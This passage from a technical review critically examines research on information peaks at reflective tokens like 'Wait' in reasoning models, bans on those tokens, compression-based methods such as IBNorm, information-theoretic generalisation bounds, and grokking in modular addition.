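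Pairing each trace with the answer to a different problem would test this. If the information still peaked at "Wait", the peak would not depend on the particular answer. Qian and colleagues do not report this control or one that rescales all the states to the same length.

### How unusual the peaks are

The outlier rule flags some steps in almost any series. If the scores followed a normal distribution, it would flag about 0.35% of them, or 1.8 steps in 512. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had 2.6 flagged steps. HSIC scores are unlikely to be normally distributed, because they cannot be negative and may have a long upper tail. In a series drawn from an exponential distribution, the rule flags 1/(4 × 3^1.5) of the steps, or 4.8%, which is the same as the highest rate in the table.

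In normally distributed noise, the points flagged as peaks would lie on average about 2.2 interquartile ranges above the median. The peak heights of 2.60 and 2.75 for two of the Qwen models are not much greater.

Random outliers would not favour particular words, so the words found at peaks are better evidence than the number of peaks. But Qian and colleagues count how often each word appears at peaks without comparing this with how often it appears elsewhere. If "So" made up 10% of peaks, it would be ten times overrepresented if it were 1% of all tokens, but not overrepresented if it were 10%. The fairest comparison would be with other words that begin sentences.

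The lists also include words that have little to do with reflection. "The", "To" and "and" were prominent for the 7B Qwen model, and "the" and "we" for QwQ-32B. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, "Admin", "She" and "He" appeared as well.

Yauw and colleagues partially replicated the study on three of the same models, using 200 problems in each of four domains. On grade-school mathematics, they found at least one peak in 96.5% of problems for the Llama model, 63% for the 7B Qwen model and only 35% for the 14B one. In the original study, the 14B model averaged 18 peaks per trace. The two studies used different problems and perhaps different kernel widths, but a rule that flags noise should find at least one peak in about 83% of normal series with 512 independent steps.

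The kernel width also affected which words the peaks fell on. With a width of 25 or less, the 7B model's peaks in mathematics and code fell mostly on punctuation and spaces. At 100 or more, they fell on words such as "So", "Let" and "That". On logic problems, the share of traces with any peak was 41.5% at a width of 10, zero at 25 and 50, and 60.5% at 200. Qian and colleagues searched widths between 50 and 400 but do not say what the search optimised, so their choice of width may partly explain why peaks fell on reflective words.

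Yauw and colleagues also generated three random traces per problem and found that the peaks overlapped little between traces. The highest average overlap was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence against the peaks, because the overlap formula compares positions, and the same word rarely falls at the same position in differently worded traces.

They also report that "genuine" solutions have fewer peaks than "lucky" ones, which would reverse the original idea, but the figures do not support this. For the 14B model, the 68 genuine and 120 lucky problems add up to 188, exactly the number the model solved in all three attempts, so the two groups differ only in whether their peaks recur. A genuine problem must have at least one peak in every trace, while more than half of all problems had none, so it is hard to see how the genuine group could have fewer.

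### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Reasoning training raised the average HSIC score in all five pairs of models, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. Qian and colleagues suggest that reasoning models encode more information relevant to correct reasoning. Longer state vectors could also raise the score. With a wide kernel of fixed width, making the state vectors of both the trace and the answer 11% longer would raise it by half.

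Models without reasoning training also have peaks. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had higher peaks (3.36) than four of the five reasoning models in the comparison. Peaks were higher after reasoning training in every before-and-after pair of models, including two pairs tested on science and medical questions, but sometimes only slightly.

Each model also wrote its own text, so a model that rarely writes "Hmm" cannot have many peaks at that word, whatever its states contain. Running both models of a pair on the same trace would separate the effect of training on the states from its effect on the wording.

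### The error bounds

Qian and colleagues connect the peaks to accuracy with two theorems. One gives a minimum for the probability of a wrong answer and the other a maximum. With Y for the correct answer and Zⱼ for the state at step j, the maximum is

error ≤ ½ [ H(Y) − Σⱼ I(Y; Zⱼ | Z₁, …, Zⱼ₋₁) ].

Each term in the sum is the information that a state adds to all the earlier ones. The experiment instead measures the information in each state separately. If two states contain the same 1 bit about the answer, each measures 1 bit alone, but together they also provide 1 bit. If the answer is whether two coin flips match and each state records one flip, each measures 0 bits alone, but together they provide 1 bit. A state at a peak could therefore add nothing to the sum, and a state at a low point could add a lot.

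If the information is calculated exactly, the sum cannot depend on the peaks. The first state comes from the end of the prompt and almost surely identifies the prompt. Qian and colleagues used temperature 0, at which the model always picks its most probable token. The prompt therefore determines every later state, and all the terms after the first are zero. They would also be zero with random sampling.

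The upper bound then implies zero error, because each problem has one correct answer and the first state already contains all of H(Y), yet real models make mistakes. The proof assumes an ideal decoder that picks the most probable answer given the states, with no limit on computation, so the bound does not apply to the model's own answers. The lower bound does apply, but it too depends only on the total information, which is fixed before the model writes its first word.

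In the conference version, Qian and colleagues add that the total has a ceiling and that longer traces can accumulate noise. They still argue that peaks may raise the total for a trace of fixed length. A version of the argument based on usable information could support that claim, but it would require estimating what each state adds for a given decoder.

### What happens when a model cannot write the words

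Qian and colleagues tested whether the words matter by setting the probability of generating them to zero. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell substantially, while banning the same number of other, randomly chosen tokens made little difference. However, accuracy sometimes rose as they banned more of the words. They noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead.

The random control is weak unless its tokens were about as common as "So" and "Let", which occur all the time in mathematical arguments. A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more, and most of them hardly ever occur in such arguments, so banning a few at random would usually have no effect.

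Even with a better control, banning the words would test the effect of the words, not of the information in the peak state. The model computes that state before it chooses the word, so the first time the ban takes effect, the state and any information in it are unchanged. Only the text from that point on changes. To test the information, a researcher would have to alter the state while keeping the word, or replace the word while leaving the state alone.

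Later studies of banning reflective words mostly found less harm. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) took its list from the 15 most frequent words in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on competition problems. Banning the listed words shortened reasoning while keeping accuracy acceptable. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the probability of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however", and accuracy on MATH500 remained stable at every difficulty level. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocked "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability, which was typical of reflections that merely confirm earlier work. This shortened outputs without reducing performance.

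*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) added the missing control for frequency. The table shows the percentage of problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in a single attempt, averaged over five runs.

| Benchmark | No ban | Reflective words banned | Equally common words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 63.7 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
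| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.4 |

On all four benchmarks, banning reflective words hurt scores less, or helped them more, than banning other common words. Qian and colleagues found the opposite with their random control. Banning reflective words did lower the smaller 1.5B model's mathematics scores, from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME and from 78.6% to 75.6% on GSM8K, but banning equally common words lowered both slightly further.

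Two differences make the studies hard to compare. Yu and colleagues stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens, and a ban that shortens traces can raise accuracy simply by letting more of them finish. Their list also omits nine of the 15 words that Qian and colleagues kept for one of their applications, including "So", "But", "Then", "Since" and "Therefore". A model may need those words for ordinary deduction, even if it can do without "Hmm".

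The 7B model still checked its work when the words were banned, according to another language model's classification of the responses. In one answer to a GSM8K problem, it wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding" and then corrected a total from 170 to 350. So a ban with no effect on accuracy does not show that reflection is useless, and counting the words is a poor way to measure how much a model reflects.

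### Two methods based on the peaks

Qian and colleagues turned the finding into two methods that need no training. One of them, Representation Recycling, passes a state through the same middle or late layer twice. Finding the peaks requires the correct answer, which is unavailable in normal use, so the method acts whenever the model generates a word from a list compiled earlier. It improved accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks for both models tested. The largest reported gain was a relative 20% for the 8B Llama model on AIME 2024. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so a rise from ten correct answers to twelve would be a gain of that size.

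When the model finishes with tokens left in its budget, the other method adds a word such as "So" or "Hmm" to make it continue. On GSM8K, the 8B Llama model's accuracy levelled off at a budget of about 1,024 tokens without the method and kept rising with it. On AIME 2024, accuracy with the method was slightly lower at some intermediate budgets and higher above 6,144 tokens.

Both methods may be useful, but neither result depends on the information estimates. The recycling method needs a comparison with repeating a layer at other common words. The other method needs a comparison with an equally long continuation that begins with a neutral phrase, since the gain may come from the extra reasoning and not from the word that prompts it.

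### The case for the finding

The finding is easiest to defend as a claim about positions, without the claim about mutual information. A score can help find important steps without being in bits, and this one picked out similar words in several models, though the kernel width affected which ones. Yauw and colleagues also found that on average 82% of peaks fell on tokens that the model settled on only in roughly the last 15% of its layers. However, they describe such tokens as common, and without knowing how common, we cannot tell how far 82% exceeds chance.

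Stronger support comes from studies that do not use HSIC. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the answer along a trace and found that "wait" often appears near a sudden jump. The word tends to introduce a reconsideration or a new idea before the jump, and a check of a solution the model has already reached after it. This fits the idea that usable information about the answer rises in bursts, but "wait" does not always come before the gain.

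*Thought Anchors* provides causal evidence. It measures a sentence's importance by generating many new continuations from that point in the trace and measuring the change in average accuracy. The most important sentences were consistently those that planned the next steps or dealt with uncertainty, and "Let", "Wait" and "Hmm" often begin such sentences. This is compatible with the finding that banning the words did not reduce accuracy, because a model can write the same kind of sentence with a different opening.

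## Testing whether compression explains behaviour

Banning words such as "Wait" could not show whether the information in a model's states matters, and claims about compression have a similar weakness. A curve of input information only describes a model, and the benchmark correlations from pretraining show only that two measurements vary together. To show that a model performs well because it compresses its input, researchers have to change how much it compresses and rule out the intervention's other effects as the cause. A few have tried this in language models, but the gains they report have other plausible causes. The best-controlled experiment used small transformers and found that compression followed the behaviour instead of causing it.

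### What an explanation has to do

Suppose someone claims that one model answers questions better than another because its states are more compressed. The claim should meet four requirements.

- It should predict new cases. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, defined a measure of when compression happens using 15 training runs, then tested it on 15 new ones and got nearly the same result. By contrast, the idea that models need about 7 billion parameters to compress fits the OLMo2 models but not SmolLM2 or Pythia.
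- It should survive controls for size and loss. Of two models with the same number of parameters and the same loss, the more compressed one should still do better. Otherwise the information estimate may only repeat what the loss already shows.
- The behaviour should change when someone changes the compression by itself.
- It should say which behaviour will change. "Better performance" is too vague to fail. Li and colleagues come closer, because they link expansion to memorising short phrases and compression to using longer context, though only by correlation.

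### Equal information, unequal behaviour

Information values alone cannot meet these requirements, because models with the same values can behave in opposite ways. On a set of yes/no questions where each answer is correct half the time, one model could always be right and another always wrong. Either model's answer determines the correct one, so H(Y|answer) is zero and the answer carries 1 bit about the truth. A model that answers at random gives 0 bits but gets half the questions right, which is more than the model that is always wrong.

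Usable information also fails to distinguish the models if the analyst trains a new decoder, because that decoder will learn to reverse the wrong answers. It can distinguish them only if the permitted decoder is the one the model itself uses.

Re-encoding causes a related problem inside a network. Mehendale and Chopra trained small networks, starting from different random weights, to add two numbers modulo 97, then passed one network's hidden activations to another's final layer. The final layer gave the right answer 1.0% of the time, the same as guessing. When they rotated the activations first, accuracy rose to 95.8%. Rotation is invertible, so it didn't change how much information the activations carried about the sum, but the final layer could use only the rotated version.

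Networks with equal information values can also differ in robustness. Alomrani describes pairs in which one network has a clearly better decision rule and withstands noise better. Because these examples are synthetic, they show that such differences can occur but not how often.

### Information that the answer does not use

A model can also keep information that has no effect on its answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in three models that accept images as well as text. They showed each model a picture and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a particular object. The pictures were 2,400 computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, some with added noise or blur, and photographs from a standard collection.

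They then trained linear probes, which are simple decoders, to recover facts about the picture from the hidden states and from the logits. Logits are the scores a model gives every token in its vocabulary before it picks one. In practice, the two highest logits are those for "yes" and "no". The table gives the probes' accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged so that each possible value counts equally.

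| What the probe sees | Colour of the object asked about | Size of that object | Whether a photo includes a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| Best hidden state | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 56% | 50% |
| Top 70 or so logits | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| Top 500 or so logits | 85% | 87% | 92% |

The probes could recover an object's colour, size or material from the logits even when the question did not mention that property, although they did better when it did. For the photographs, none of the questions in the last column were about people.

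So information about people's attributes reaches the output, spread across the scores for words the model would not produce. An ideal bottleneck for the yes/no answer would have discarded it. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that these attributes do not in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no". They also warn that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

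It is hard to call their survival a failure, though, because the next question in the conversation might be about the person. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single target, so whether it has compressed too little depends on which future questions the analyst includes in Y.

The logits also contain less information about some relevant properties than the summary of the findings suggests. Noise in a picture is relevant because adding it often changes the model's answer, and the paper says the noise level can be recovered with high accuracy from the top two logits. For the generated scenes, however, the probe's error was 0.78 in Qwen and 0.77 in the other two models, while always guessing the average would give an error of 1.00.

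### Normalisation layers designed to compress

Interventions are stronger evidence than probes, provided that the comparison is fair. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IBNorm*, changed the normalisation layers of language models. The usual method, LayerNorm, takes the numbers in a hidden state, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. IBNorm first pulls each number x towards the mean:

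x′ = μ + sign(x − μ) f(|x − μ|).

The three versions of f are r/λ, ln(1 + r/λ) and tanh(r/λ), where r is the distance from the mean. The logarithm and tanh shrink extreme values more strongly than moderate ones. A larger λ means more compression, and most experiments used λ = 4.

Zou and colleagues trained GPT-2 at two sizes and Llama at sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Every model had a higher average benchmark score with the best version of IBNorm than with LayerNorm.

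The linear version provides a control that they do not seem to have intended. Dividing every distance by λ leaves the mean at μ and changes the standard deviation to σ/λ. LayerNorm's usual step then gives

(x′ − μ) / (σ/λ) = (x − μ) / σ,

which is ordinary LayerNorm. Apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero, the two methods are identical, so they should score the same. The table shows how much each gained over LayerNorm. The language-model scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the last row is for an image classifier.

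| Model | Linear version | Best other version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 60M | +0.8 points | +1.4 points |
| Llama 130M | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Llama 350M | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Llama 1B | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| GPT-2 124M | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| GPT-2 355M | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet | +4.3 | +5.3 |

In the GPT-2 models and the vision transformer, most of the gain appears without compression. A difference of 4.3 points on ImageNet is too large to be chance, so the training runs probably differed in some other way, or the code does not match the published formula. The three larger Llama models are better evidence for the method, because the linear version scored almost the same as LayerNorm and the other versions did better.

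Even those gains are hard to interpret, because the models were close to guessing on many of the tests. With tanh, the 1B model scored 50.8% on a test with two options per question and 11.7% on one with about ten. Scores also vary between runs. Two sets of results for the linear version of Llama 60M, with the same λ, differ by 2.5 points on one benchmark, which is more than any average gain in a language model.

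The theory behind IBNorm does not establish that compression is responsible either. The logarithm and tanh are strictly increasing, so the added step never turns two different values into the same one and removes no exact information. Zou and colleagues also state a theorem that IBNorm always gives a strictly higher value of I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) for β between 0 and 1. This cannot be true of the linear version, which produces the same representation as LayerNorm. (The version in their appendix allows a tie.)

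A higher value would not necessarily be better. Their plots use β = 1, and at that setting a layer that erased all information would get the best possible score, as the constant code does in the 1999 problem.

Pulling in extreme values could help for reasons unrelated to information, such as making training more stable. One control would replace tanh with a function that pushes values away from the mean, such as sinh, and train the model with the same settings and random seeds. If sinh helped as much as tanh, compression could not be the reason. Another control would limit only the few largest values.

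Zou and colleagues report that IBNorm helps with recalling facts but does less well on reasoning benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, which they attribute to strong compression removing intermediate results. Their scores do not fit this account, since GPQA had the largest gain of the six benchmarks in the 1B model with tanh, rising from 26.9% to 29.9%.

### Compression as a training objective

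*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* makes compression part of training. The goal is the lowest matrix-based entropy that still allows the best possible prediction. Its algorithm, Gated Phase Transition, switches between memorisation and compression phases depending on how training is going.

In GPT-2, trained on web text, the method halved the entropy and reduced the prediction loss by 4.8%. For a loss of 3.3 nats per token, that would be a reduction of about 0.16 nats, which is large for a change in the training objective. In a separate multiplication task, performance on problems unlike the training examples improved by 35%. In a third experiment, which simulated the forgetting that happens when a model learns one thing after another, the separation between representations improved by 97%.

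The multiplication result is the most useful of these for testing an explanation, because it concerns a specific behaviour. But a method that lowers the training loss may improve multiplication for that reason alone. Comparing models at equal loss would show whether the method has any further effect. To test whether compression matters, an experimenter could keep the switching schedule but replace the entropy penalty with an ordinary penalty on large weights, or with one that raises entropy. If the gains remained, they would come from the schedule or from regularisation in general.

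Repeating the entropy measurement without the first token would also help show whether entropy fell mainly because the norm of that token's state grew.

Bottleneck fine-tuning applies the 1999 objective more directly. In the usual version, the variational information bottleneck, the network produces a mean and a variance for each coordinate of Z and then draws Z at random from that distribution. Training minimises

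−log p(y|z) + β D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ),

where r is a fixed reference distribution that does not depend on the input. Averaged over inputs, the divergence D is an upper bound on I(X;Z). Because the noise is part of the network, a fall in input information here is a real loss.

The difficulty is that the penalty does several things at once. If r is a standard Gaussian, a coordinate with mean m and variance s² costs

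½ ( m² + s² − 1 − ln s² ) nats.

With the variance fixed at 1, the compression penalty is m²/2, an ordinary penalty on large activations. The noise can also prevent overfitting on its own, as dropout does by switching off neurons at random. A fair test therefore compares the full method with one model that has the same noise and β = 0, and another that has a penalty on activation size but no noise. Compression explains the improvement only if the full method beats both.

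Zou and colleagues list practical obstacles to using explicit bottleneck objectives in large models. Some of these objectives need an additional network to estimate information, which requires many samples and is awkward to fit into a model that generates one token at a time.

An experiment by Kawaguchi and colleagues suggests that input information alone does not determine how well a network generalises. They trained 216 small networks to sort points on a plane into five classes and forced every network's estimated input information to about 1.5, roughly half its usual value. The networks still differed in their generalisation gap, the difference between their loss on new data and on training data. Training a model to keep more input information can also help. When Wang and colleagues trained OPT-2.7B to make its tokens easier to recover, its accuracy at classifying news rose by more than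 5 points. If training for more input information and training for less can both improve a model, the gains may come from something the two methods share.

### What generalisation bounds can guarantee

The best theoretical defence of compression is a proof that it limits the generalisation gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues replaced the earlier exponential dependence on I(X;Z) with a much milder one. If the encoder, meaning the layers that compute Z, does not depend on the training examples, the main part of the bound is proportional to

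√( I(X;Z|Y) / n ).

Here n is the number of examples, and I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z carries about the input X beyond its information about the target Y. In the earlier example with four inputs, this excess is 1 bit for an exact copy and 0 for the code that merges each half. The bound therefore does not increase when Z keeps information about the target.

When the encoder learns from the same examples, the bound needs another term:

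√( ( I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) ) / n ),

where φ is the encoder, S is the training set, and I(φ;S) measures how much the encoder has absorbed from that particular set. To see why, imagine an encoder that memorises the correct yes/no label of every training example and outputs "no" for anything else. Its representation carries at most 1 bit about the input and predicts the training labels perfectly, but it fails on every new case where the answer is "yes". Such an encoder is highly compressed in the sense of I(X;Z) and has learned nothing general.

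The main theorems assume finitely many possible inputs and encoders, a loss with a maximum value, and examples drawn independently from one distribution. Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether networks that retain less information about their inputs have smaller generalisation gaps, using 540 image classifiers and adding noise to estimate the information. They did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between input information and the gap. Adding the encoder term raised the rank correlation only to 0.86, but it raised the linear correlation much more. The networks also differed in architecture, batch size and weight decay, any of which could have affected both the information and the gap.

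Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, are not persuaded by bounds of this kind. They argue that generalisation depends more on whether representations form tight clusters, and that I(X;Z) does not reflect how simple an encoder is. Their own bound uses the number of nats needed to describe the representations of the training and test examples together, with a code that does not know which examples are which. For a task with K classes, it is

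2 √( (2 × description length + K + 2) / n ).

This description length can be small for a simple encoder even when I(X;Z) is infinite. But if each of 100,000 tokens counts as a class, K alone requires about 40 million independent examples to lower the bound to 0.1.

These results currently explain little about large language models. Because a transformer almost surely keeps the whole prompt, the exact value of I(X;Z|Y) is the entropy of the prompt given the target, which cannot explain why one model generalises better than another. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) derives bounds in which information loss from irreversible operations is one of three factors, and for a transformer that factor would presumably be zero for the same reason.

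The encoder term is also very hard to measure. A rough upper limit for a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each is 112 billion bits. If each of OLMo2 7B's 4 trillion training tokens were an independent example, the square root would be about 0.14 before constant factors. But tokens in the same document are far from independent. If the examples are instead documents of 1,000 tokens, the square root is 4.4, which is more than a language model's typical loss, so the bound would guarantee nothing. The encoder may hold much less information about its training data than the upper limit, but measuring how much would involve repeating the pretraining on many different datasets.

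The bound also concerns the gap between training loss and loss on new text, which matters little in pretraining. If a model sees most passages only once, its loss on them is already close to its loss on new text, whatever the model compresses. People who compare language models want to know why one has a lower loss than another, or reasons better at the same loss, and the bound does not explain either.

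Fine-tuning is a more promising case. The simpler bound applies if a researcher freezes a pretrained model and trains only a small classifier on top, provided the new examples were not in the pretraining data. With 1,000 examples and an excess of 300 bits, the square root in the bound is about 0.46 in the units of the theorem.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for rounded representations, which could make the theory measurable. The analyst rounds the states, computes the information that remains, and adds twice the largest change in loss that the rounding can cause. Coarser rounding lowers the information but raises the added loss term, so choosing wider bins does not automatically improve the bound. For a language model, one can then test how coarsely a layer's states can be rounded before the model's predictions suffer. Von Strauss's results suggest that such rounding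 may not remove much information, since rounding to 4 bits per coordinate still left nearly all sampled prompts distinct.

### Modular addition as a test case

In their main experiment, Mehendale and Chopra used different methods to study grokking, where a model learns its training examples long before it can answer unseen ones correctly. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which it had to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 97. The model saw 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs of a and b, and learned these within 250 steps. The onset of grokking, defined as the first step with 95% accuracy on unseen pairs, came between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

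Exact mutual information cannot detect the model's change from failing on unseen pairs to getting them all right. As long as every pair has its own hidden state, that state carries log₂ 9,409 ≈ 13.2 bits about the input and log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits about the answer, both before and after the change.

Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured compression in the weights, using effective rank, which is low when a few directions dominate a weight matrix. After step 4,000, the effective rank of the matrix feeding the feed-forward network fell by about 60% in models that grokked and by 15–23% in models that only memorised. Greater compression accompanied generalisation, but the fall was steepest about 900 steps after the onset, and in 28 of 29 runs it began only after accuracy on unseen pairs had started to rise.

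Timing alone does not establish the cause, so they also forced the matrix to have low rank from the start by writing it as a product of two narrower matrices. This factorisation can itself change how fast a network learns, so the proper control is a product of the same form with no limit on the rank. Each row of the table covers five runs, and the average onset includes only runs that grokked.

| Weight matrix | Runs that grokked | Average onset |
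|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | Step 10,500 |
| Product, no limit | 5 | 14,100 |
| Product, rank 32 | 5 | 14,350 |
| Product, rank 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
| Product, rank 16 | 3 | 16,417 |
| Product, rank 8 | 1 | 12,500 |

The final solution needs only about 13 directions of this matrix, so rank limits of 16 or more are high enough to allow it. If low rank caused grokking, these limits should have made it happen earlier, but they did not. Limiting the rank of the embedding matrix was worse, with 15 of 20 runs failing to grok.

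The control changed the conclusion in a simpler network without attention. Writing the matrix as a product moved the onset of grokking from about step 12,500 to step 1,700, and then limiting the rank to 64 delayed it to step 2,450. Comparing only the rank-limited network with the ordinary one would have wrongly suggested that low rank made grokking five times faster.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause. The evidence supports this for the rank of weights in models trained on modular arithmetic, though with only five runs per setting. It does not rule out that other kinds of compression, such as clustering of hidden states, help cause grokking.

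Probing for a meaningful feature, instead of measuring compression, also gives only a partial answer. A network that has learned modular addition represents numbers as waves, and Mehendale and Chopra tracked how closely the weights matched single waves. This measure rose before grokking began in nearly every transformer that grokked. It also rose in all seven that never grokked, so finding the feature was not enough to predict grokking.

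Interventions on the components show how the model gets its answer. It assigns each number a an angle, θₐ = 2πka/97, for a few values of the frequency k, and stores the cosine and sine. Multiplying these for the two inputs gives

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.

The answer is the number whose angle matches the sum. Since angles wrap around a circle, the model gets the remainder without dividing.

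If this account is right, removing the wave components from the model's output should destroy its performance, and keeping only those components should preserve it. At the onset, the loss on the training pairs was 16.2 without the wave components and 0.12 with only those components. About 3,000 steps earlier, the two losses were 4.8 and 2.09, because the model still relied partly on memorised answers. Keeping only the strongest directions of a weight matrix also preserved over 99% of the accuracy on unseen pairs, while keeping an equal number of random directions preserved at most 12.5%.

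This account meets the requirements that the compression curve does not, because it predicts which behaviour will change after which intervention. It also predicts the amount of compression. The trained transformers used about four frequencies, each of which needs a cosine and a sine, so the solution should occupy about eight directions. The measured number was between 7.7 and 8.8 in three of the weight matrices. However, knowing that a matrix uses eight directions would not show that the model adds angles.

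Such a complete account is possible because modular addition has a short, exact solution that researchers can write down. No one has such a solution for most of what a large language model does. A compression measure can still help researchers choose where to intervene first by showing which layers or training steps change most.
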